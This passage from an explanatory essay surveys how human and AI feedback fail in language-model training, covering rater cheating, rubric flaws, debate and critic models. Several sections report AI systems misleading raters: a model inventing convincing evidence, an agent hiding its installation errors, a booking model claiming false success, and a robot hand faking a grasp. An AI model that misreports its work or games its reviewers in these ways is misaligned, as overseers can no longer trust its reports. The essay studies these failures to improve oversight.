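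The contractor's doubt is reasonable. If honest raters pick the better answer 84% of the time and a tenth of raters deliberately pick the one they think is worse, the better answer still wins 77% of comparisons. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.66 to 1.22, which weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it. If that tenth chose at random instead, the gap would shrink only to 1.42. One saboteur among hundreds of raters would have hardly any effect.

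Someone who always picks the worst answer is also easy to catch. Such a rater would agree with honest colleagues only about 27% of the time. On 20 rechecked items, that is roughly 5 agreements, compared with about 15 for an honest rater. A rater who chooses at random is harder to catch, and one who sabotaged only one subject would be harder still. Specialist projects are more vulnerable because a few people may supply all the ratings. If only three cardiologists judge a certain type of heart case, two of them can reverse the result.

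### Effects on the finished models

Neither Cox nor New Scientist showed that any released model had become worse. Cox's account of AI use on OpenAI's projects rests on internal documents and three anonymous contractors. It gives no rate, only "tons" caught among thousands, and doesn't establish how many ratings came from chatbots or how many of those OpenAI removed before training. The fourth contractor's bad choices may not have been on an OpenAI project.

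Both reports raise the possibility of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and quality. A 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on such output causes lasting damage, including the loss of rarer kinds of content. But Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this was a worst case that probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data prevents it. IBTimes Australia also noted that Cox's report doesn't prove collapse in OpenAI's systems.

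Ratings also differ from the text in those experiments, because a contractor who lets a chatbot choose between two answers adds a choice to the training data rather than new text. The risk of lost variety is more direct when contractors use chatbots to write prompts or example answers. Carol was using one model to invent scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files.

Cox mentions signs of collapse in existing models and links to 404 Media's story about "Elias Thorne", a character who keeps turning up in chatbots' fiction. Cornell researchers sampled 20,000 stories from several companies' models and found that the same 11 words, including names such as Elias and jobs such as lighthouse keeper, appeared in more than 88% of them. One of the researchers, Sil Hamilton, attributed the pattern largely to developers training on data generated by one another's models. Developers did that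 openly, so the repetition isn't evidence that raters cheated.

OpenAI could test the effect of the cheating by training two reward models. The first would leave out ratings from the contractors it dismissed, and the second would leave out the same number of ratings chosen at random, so that both models had equal amounts of data. OpenAI could then see which model better predicted choices that people had made under supervision.

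## Errors that raters cannot see

Honest, careful raters can also all make the same mistake. A majority vote improves accuracy when each rater is usually right and their mistakes are independent. But suppose the nurse receives a cash-flow forecast that leaves out sales tax, and 70% of raters would miss the omission. A majority of three raters will approve the forecast 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always will. Agreement rates won't reveal the problem either, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

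### Being right and looking right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether it looks correct to a person with limited time, and how well it scores with a reward model trained on such people's judgements. Developers want correct answers but train on the reward model's scores, which inherit the weaknesses of the human judgements.

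Suppose a model often has to work out whether a small business will break even. Raters approve answers with a well-hidden mistake as often as correct answers, so the reward model gives both a score of 1, and it gives answers with an obvious mistake a score of 0. If the KL penalty's β is 0.5, the ideal policy changes as follows.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 70% |
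| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 50% | 12% |
| Wrong, with a hidden mistake | 10% | 18% |

The model has improved a great deal, but its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Hidden mistakes rose from 17% of its wrong answers before training to 60% afterwards. If the model had been unable to find any correct answers, the same percentages would have applied to everything it wrote, and raters would have approved of its answers far more often after training even though all of them were wrong.

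Training makes approved answers more common, whatever the reason for the approval, so it can reinforce errors that raters miss even if the model has no intention to deceive. These errors get through because raters can't or don't check the answer, whereas flattery wins approval by telling them what they want to hear.

### Confidence, length and format

Raters are more likely to miss a mistake when the answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first tested which faults affect people's opinion of an answer. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreported details from the prompt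 lowered it much less.

The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected how they marked its errors. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, and the crowdworkers had been told to judge truth regardless of the prompt. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in them.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously, and in simpler or more complex language. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

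The evidence on complex wording is weaker. It didn't significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found that complex answers did contain fewer errors. Overall quality scores correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53), but good answers may simply sound more confident. The researchers also knew their hypothesis when they estimated the true error rates.

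Length and format have similar effects. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models tend to overrate long answers, bullet lists and jargon, probably because these features were common in the answers that people chose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the ratings, and that model rankings based on public votes change substantially when adjusted for length. These biases matter more if Lambert is right that RLHF is best understood through its effect on style.

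Developers can't just penalise length, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two correction methods that weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Correcting one bias can also cause training to reinforce another. For example, a model that no longer gets a higher reward for writing more might get one for sounding more certain.

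Some reward models now seem to be biased towards concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. One, based on an older model called DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, perhaps because their developers overcorrected for the bias towards verbose answers. One of these four chose correctly 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

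### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would lead a model to make mistakes that people can't see. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check people's verdicts.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one with a reward model built for this task and one with a general reward model built from Arena's votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

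People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten university students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

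| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people judged correct, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of people's verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. People accepted about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers in the reading task and 18 points more in programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain them. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance.

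In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In programming, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students had to rely more on their tests.

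The students worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The imperfect reward was therefore the likely cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original paper's reward was much more imperfect than it would be in normal training. They found in the original paper's code that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of it, which left out the information needed for the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, so it could do little except guess and argue well. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same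 letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

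The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because people judging similar arguments in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those people had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the choice.

Their criticism greatly weakens the reading result as evidence about normal training, because a developer would not knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. They measured whether the model became more accurate but not whether its remaining mistakes became harder to catch, and both can happen at once, as in the break-even example. The programming result has held up better. The code for that experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions,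 which is a smaller fault, and a reward based on two easy tests is close to how people really check a program.

Wen's results are still good evidence that a model learns to convince people when it is trained on questions it can't answer, with a reward that doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. That could happen with questions at the limit of a model's ability, which its raters may also struggle to judge. The experiments used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and don't show how often this happens in commercial training.

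### Raters who see only part of what happened

Wen's raters had the story or program in front of them. When a model acts as an agent, by running commands or using websites, the rater may see only a log or the final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation.

In one of their examples, an agent is supposed to install software, and the rater reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log has no message about the installation, the agent may never have tried it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. Let *p* be the probability the rater assigns to the second explanation.

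In an invented example, half of all attempts to install a program fail. A working installation is worth 6, no attempt is worth 0, a failure that the user can see is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because the user will waste time finding it.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value to a trusting rater (*p* = 0.1) | Value to a suspicious rater (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
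| Tries, and shows errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

The trusting rater thinks a silent log probably means that the agent did nothing, which is better than a visible failure. Training on this rater's judgements therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. In general, if *s* is what happened, *o* is what the rater saw and *G* is the true value, RLHF learns to maximise

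$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\,[\,G(s')\,]$$

where *B* is the rater's belief about what could have produced *o*. The formula gives the average value of everything that the rater thinks might have happened.

Lang and colleagues define two ways an agent can go wrong when raters cannot see everything it does. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better to the rater than an optimal agent would, and the rater overestimates it by more, on average, than they would the optimal agent. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true value so that the rater underestimates it less. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

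They prove that whenever RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of the two when compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that raters choose sensibly given what they believe. The last assumption is generous to raters. The theorem shows which kinds of failure to expect, but not how common or serious they are.

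A trusting rater encourages an agent to hide its errors, but suspicion alone doesn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the rater would prefer not to read.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for some of this. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it three times, once by luck. But sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information to make the correction. A successful installation can leave the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so ratings of that log reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward model could therefore put an absurdly high value on hiding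 errors and still fit every rating.

In the experiment with simulated bookings, a model learned to claim success because users couldn't see the failure, which is a small example of deceptive inflation. Robots can do this too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

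### Reviewing long agent tasks

Showing raters everything an agent did may not solve this problem, because the full record may be too long to read. If an agent took 500 actions and a rater has ten minutes to review them, that leaves 1.2 seconds per action. If one action ruined the result, a rater who checks 50 at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a computer-using agent. Participants missed small errors with large effects when they used a detailed display that listed the agent's steps between summaries. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. That added confidence could leave more errors unchecked if a developer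 uses raters' doubts to decide which items need a second opinion.

Other new interfaces have saved time. *HANSEL* (Zhang, 2026) let 14 participants work directly with the web pages behind an agent's answer. A user who noticed that the agent had searched in the wrong location could correct it and see the right results. The interface significantly reduced the time and effort of checking. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up facts in the records of two research tasks, and they were about a minute faster with the new interface on some types of question. But finding a fact quickly is useful only to a reviewer who already knows what to look for.

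In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants who saw an agent's run as a workflow diagram remembered 94% of its major steps, significantly more than those who read it as a chat. The diagram clearly helped when the agent had put the steps together wrongly, but it helped less when the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, because the steps themselves looked fine.

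People who label agents' work for benchmarks make such mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs from a benchmark with human labels and judged that 8 apparent successes were failures. In one, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong passes could be from about 12% to 46%. Web tasks like this are also short compared with work that takes many hours. In Zhang's example of a long and complex record, the agent took 14 steps across six pages.

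### Specialists and more time

A specialist can recognise mistakes that a generalist doesn't know enough to see, but general experience in a field may not be enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had some of the contractors who rated ChatGPT's code insert subtle bugs into it and asked others to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes. Language models still caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

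McAleese and colleagues thought reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote too few comments. They ranked missing knowledge, for example of a particular software library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. Better matching of specialists to tasks would help with missing knowledge but would do little to increase the number of comments.

More time helps people find the right answers in some tasks. The answer key for Wen's reading task, for example, came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But Casper and colleagues cite a study by William Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits, so their results don't show how much a longer limit would have reduced the effect.

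Giving raters more time is also expensive. The 2,400 judgements that cost $40,000 at ten minutes each would cost $200,000 at 50 minutes each. A developer might pay that rate to evaluate a model but not to collect hundreds of thousands of training comparisons.

### AI-written critiques

A developer can give raters help instead of more time. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge work they couldn't reliably judge alone. In one such method, a language model points out possible mistakes and the person makes the final judgment.

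In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to criticise code. Contractors inserted a bug into code, described it, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one bug, they could tell which critiques had found it. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made, rather than bugs the contractors had inserted, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

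CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, at least when the critic makes so many false claims.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". Contractors checked the problems it claimed to find, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, since the 24% seems to cover only answers it had flagged. Still, the result shows that the first rater had missed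 many faults.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a new policy on the assisted ratings, which would have been the most useful test. They warned that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF less effective. Their code samples were also short, unlike the work of today's agents.

Raters may also believe a critic when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a person there. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found evidence of this among raters checking facts. When an assistant gave a wrong judgement along with evidence and reasoning, raters did significantly worse than without help.

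### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, so each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the installation example, an opponent that could see the full record could tell the rater about the hidden error. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. This was true of judges with mainstream views and judges with sceptical ones. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind. When a lone adviser argued against what the judge initially believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges with mainstream views. Consultancy is a weak baseline,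 though, because the adviser may be arguing for the wrong answer.

*Human-AI Complementarity* used a harder comparison, with raters who had no assistance, and found that debate neither helped raters when the AI's judgement was correct nor hurt them when it was wrong. This may be because raters ignored the debate.

The newest result is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Their accuracy improved, especially if they had been unsure at first, and their confident verdicts were more reliable after the debate. When weaker AI models judged instead, the effects ranged from significant improvement to a decline. This is some evidence that people can judge debates better than weak models can, although the study covered only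 ten topics, all with known answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains why such results don't settle whether debate would make training safe. Many experiments give the debaters decisive evidence that the judge lacks, such as a story the judge hasn't read, so quoting it can be enough to resolve the dispute. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in an earlier study with weak AI judges and tasks that included mathematics and coding. The argument for safety also assumes that the debaters won't produce obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that even an honest opponent can't show where the mistake is.

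### What better practice can fix

In 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into two groups. They called a problem "tractable" if better methods could address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would require an approach that is no longer RLHF. They described the boundary as soft. The table lists the entries most relevant to errors that raters share.

| Problem | Group in 2023 | Reason given | Effect of later evidence |
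|---|---|---|---|
| Raters make simple mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and checks can reduce them | Little change |
| Raters see only part of what happened | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the model saw | Harder to fix than it seemed |
| Raters can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Human ability is limited | Assistance can move the limit |
| Raters can be misled | Fundamental | People are fallible, and training exploits this | Still likely, but of uncertain size |
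| Better ratings cost more | Fundamental | Careful judgements take more effort | Little change |

The entry on partial observation has changed most. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that it might be difficult to present all of the model's information clearly. The studies of agents suggest that this difficulty is most of the problem. People had detailed records and still missed important errors, and better displays have so far improved speed more clearly than accuracy. According to Lang's results, even a perfect understanding of raters' beliefs may not be enough if the raters can't see everything. The problem is still tractable for a short task whose whole record a person can read.

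The entry on difficult work now looks less absolute, because a contractor who uses CriticGPT's comments still supplies a human judgement that a developer can train on in the usual way. Assisted rating therefore seems to be a form of RLHF that lets people judge harder work, though no result so far shows that such help will keep up as models improve.

Wen's study of how models mislead raters seemed in 2024 to show that ordinary training could cause serious harm. Chandna and colleagues' criticism leaves the size of the effect in doubt. They argue that Wen's results reveal little about whether, or how much, training on paid annotators' ratings leads models to mislead people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say the problem has already occurred in released products. But they attribute those cases to training on users' feedback, which they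 consider importantly different from annotators' ratings.

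## How much of the raters' work AI graders and automatic checks can do

Raters cost about $17 a comparison at the prices assumed earlier, and they miss errors that software can sometimes catch, so developers look for ways to do without them. They can have an AI grader choose between answers according to written principles, have a program check answers that are plainly right or wrong, or have experts write a rubric for a grader to apply. With each method, people no longer have to judge most individual answers, but they still have other work to do.

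| Method | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Compares answers under written principles | Write and revise the principles, check the grader |
| Verifiable rewards | Runs a test or compares a result with an answer key | Build the tasks, answer keys and tests |
| Rubrics | Decides whether an answer meets each criterion | Write, weight and update the criteria, check the grader |

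### AI feedback and written principles

Anthropic's early assistant often avoided difficult questions because its raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company replaced the raters' judgements of harm with those of a language model applying about ten written principles.

The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, but that also helped with harmful requests such as breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They had the model criticise its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite the answer. They repeated this several times, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned the model on the final versions.

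The next stage was modeled on RLHF. The model wrote two answers to a harmful prompt, and a language model picked the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these AI choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the raters whose labels trained the older models had rewarded evasiveness. Some of the gain may therefore have come from using a better standard for answers, rather than from AI graders applying a standard better than people do.

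People still did a lot of the work. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts that provoked harmful answers, compared answers for helpfulness and evaluated the finished models. The researchers wrote the principles, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way. They also wrote 438 comparisons to test whether language models could recognise the better answer.

Written principles make the standard much cheaper to change. A developer that uses AI feedback can rewrite a principle and have the grader relabel the old comparisons so that they don't conflict with the new ones. Someone should still read a sample, since the grader may interpret the new wording in a way the developer didn't intend.

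In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested AI labels directly against human ones. They gave a large language model two answers and asked which was better. Because the order of the answers could affect the model's choice, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained one policy on the AI labels and another on human labels for the same data, and had people compare the two policies' answers.

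People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither distinguishable from an even split. They judged 88% of its answers to harmful prompts harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

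"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also tested training without a reward model, using a language model to score each new answer from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 74% of the time. This method avoids relying on a reward model trained on old answers, though the grader may be less accurate on answers unlike those in its own training data. The experiments trained a very small model on fairly simple tasks, so they are better evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for summarising a Reddit post than for advising a nurse about her savings.

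Anthropic has since given its written standard a larger role. It published a new constitution on January 21, 2026, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Unlike the earlier version, which was a list of separate principles, the new one explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. People at Anthropic wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expect to keep revising it.

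In 2026 Lambert wrote that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI. But Anthropic was still paying crowd workers to choose between answers six months after it published its constitution.

### Verifiable rewards

A program can assign a verifiable reward without anyone's opinion of the answer. Someone writes a task whose result the program can check, and the model attempts it many times. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. For example, a task might ask how many loaves the nurse's bakery must sell each month to break even if it has fixed costs of $6,000 a month and earns $3 on each loaf after ingredients. The answer is 2,000, and a program can check a million responses against it without a rater.

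Developers also use automatic checks to make preference pairs, in which a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer prompts a model once with that rule and once without it, and treats the first poem as the better response to the full request. A program can check that each sentence starts with "g", but it can't assess whether the poem is good.

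A check can also work correctly and still approve an answer that doesn't suit the user. If the $6,000 leaves out a tax, 2,000 loaves is the right answer to the exercise but bad advice for the nurse, and someone has to notice that the exercise doesn't match her situation. Tests can also be too easy, as in the experiment where a model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests but often failed harder ones.

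The people who build tasks have to keep making new ones, even after they have a large collection. If every attempt at a task passes, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A better model therefore needs harder tasks. Lambert says developers now pay people for such tasks as well as for prompts.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

Rubrics extend automatic marking to answers with no single correct result. The largest public example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation.

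Each criterion is worth between 10 points, for something important that an answer should include, and −10, for a dangerous mistake. A grader, originally GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each one. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn. Suppose a patient has missed a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The rubric has three desirable items worth 7, 5 and 8 points, and a penalty of 8 for recommending a double dose. An answer that includes the first and third items scores 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it also recommends the double dose, it scores 7 out of 20, or 35%.

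Once experts have written the criteria, anyone can reuse them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) applied 41,180 expert-written criteria to the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38% of the available points. At one minute per criterion, a clinician would have needed nearly 700 hours to do the marking. The researchers had no clinical training, so they couldn't have done it themselves.

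Reuse also carries the experts' mistakes and assumptions into new places. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. The translated rubric for a Brazilian conversation about chest pain gave 9 points for naming Brazil's emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models earned those points, but 48 earned them when the rubric asked for Japan's number, 119. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 51% under the translated rubric and 84% under the adapted one.

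More than a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected were in the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised advice to stop the same medicine. But the models ranked in nearly the same order under the translated rubrics as under the adapted ones. A flawed rubric may be good enough for picking the better of two models, but a developer that trained on its scores would teach its model the flaws.

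Adapting an existing rubric takes less work than writing a new one. A language model adapted translated medical criteria for Japan and cited its sources, and specialist physicians then chose between its draft, the plain translation and their own wording. They wrote their own wording for only 4.4% of the criteria. The model was good at replacing foreign drugs and institutions with Japanese ones, but it tended to add detail. Physicians were needed to delete criteria, split them and decide how many points each deserved.

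### How well AI graders match experts

A rubric saves work only if the AI grader applies it roughly as experts would. Researchers often measure this with a version of the F1 score that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. In a random sample of 3,000 HealthBench examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against physicians, who scored 0.68 against each other. OpenAI had reported a similar result.

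Newer graders appear to do better. Hisada and colleagues tested nine set-ups of current models on 997 verdicts about the Japanese criteria and got scores from 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.76 between physicians. But the test favoured the graders, because they were scored against final verdicts that the team had reached after resolving disagreements, while physicians were scored against other individual physicians, whose own mistakes also lowered the score.

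The physicians agreed with each other 75.6% of the time. By the calculation used earlier for InstructGPT's raters, each physician would be right about 86% of the time, which is close to the best grader's score. The comparison is only approximate, because accuracy and F1 are different measures and physicians may share mistakes, but it suggests that the best graders, which cost very little, apply these criteria about as well as one physician.

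Validating a grader properly can take a lot of expert work. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, checked its automatic grader against two groups of physicians totaling 135 people, and each group supplied 82,500 matched verdicts. The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but didn't state an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan. No grader, however accurate, can match every physician in such cases.

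An AI grader might also favour its own answers, or answers in a similar style. A developer can measure this by comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores for answers from several models. Suppose a grader gives its own answers 60% and a rival's 50%, while physicians give them 55% and 50%. The grader has overrated its own answers by 5 percentage points. If the physicians had also given its answers 60%, the grader's higher score for them would reflect better answers.

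The HealthBench studies don't establish how large this self-preference bias is. Hisada's main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 18 models it graded. When the researchers regraded nine models with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average effect of adapting the rubrics hardly changed. That supports their conclusion about the rubrics, but it doesn't isolate self-preference. The physicians judged only one existing commercial model's answers, so their verdicts can't show whether each grader favoured itself.

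### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single medical error into each of a set of answers written by a different model, OpenAI's o3. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses and missed warnings. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged about 80% of the errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment.

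HealthBench's rubrics most often gave the same score to the original answers and the versions altered to contain an error. Counting ties as half, they ranked the original higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred did not change the score. The rubrics worked best when a criterion mentioned the altered fact, but nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. Two other graders produced a similar pattern, so a better grader alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

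Farrow and colleagues tested software that searches for evidence about each claim in an answer. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the altered answers that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong. A developer could have clinicians check the flagged claims, but it would have to pay them to look at a lot of sound answers.

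These results affect training as well as testing, because developers can use rubric scores as rewards. The model is then not penalised for errors the rubric doesn't cover, and training hard on the score risks overoptimisation, where the score rises but the answers get worse. Someone has to read whole answers occasionally, without the rubric, to find what it misses.

### Sending only some items to people

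A developer can let AI label everything and have people check only the labels most likely to be wrong. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one in which a language model labels each item and explains its choice, a second program checks the label's quality, and people redo the worst labels.

The number of cases that need people depends on how accurate the AI is. *ACT as Human* (2025) has one model criticise another's labels and sends the suspicious ones to people. If the first model is 85% accurate, an ideal critic would send people only the 15% of labels that are wrong. Real critics miss some errors, but adding a 10% buffer to the human budget almost eliminated the resulting loss of performance on four of six datasets and greatly reduced it on the other two. The paper therefore recommends measuring the AI's accuracy before deciding how many labels to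 buy from people. Its tests covered general labelling, where an item usually has a correct label, not preferences between chatbot answers.

Suppose an AI grader labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,500 wrong. A critic flags 2,000 labels, including 1,200 of the wrong ones. If people correct all the errors among the flagged labels, 300 wrong labels remain. But if people check only flagged labels, the developer won't know about those 300. The developer also can't estimate the grader's accuracy from the flagged labels, because 60% of them were wrong, compared with 15% of all labels. People need to check some randomly chosen labels too.

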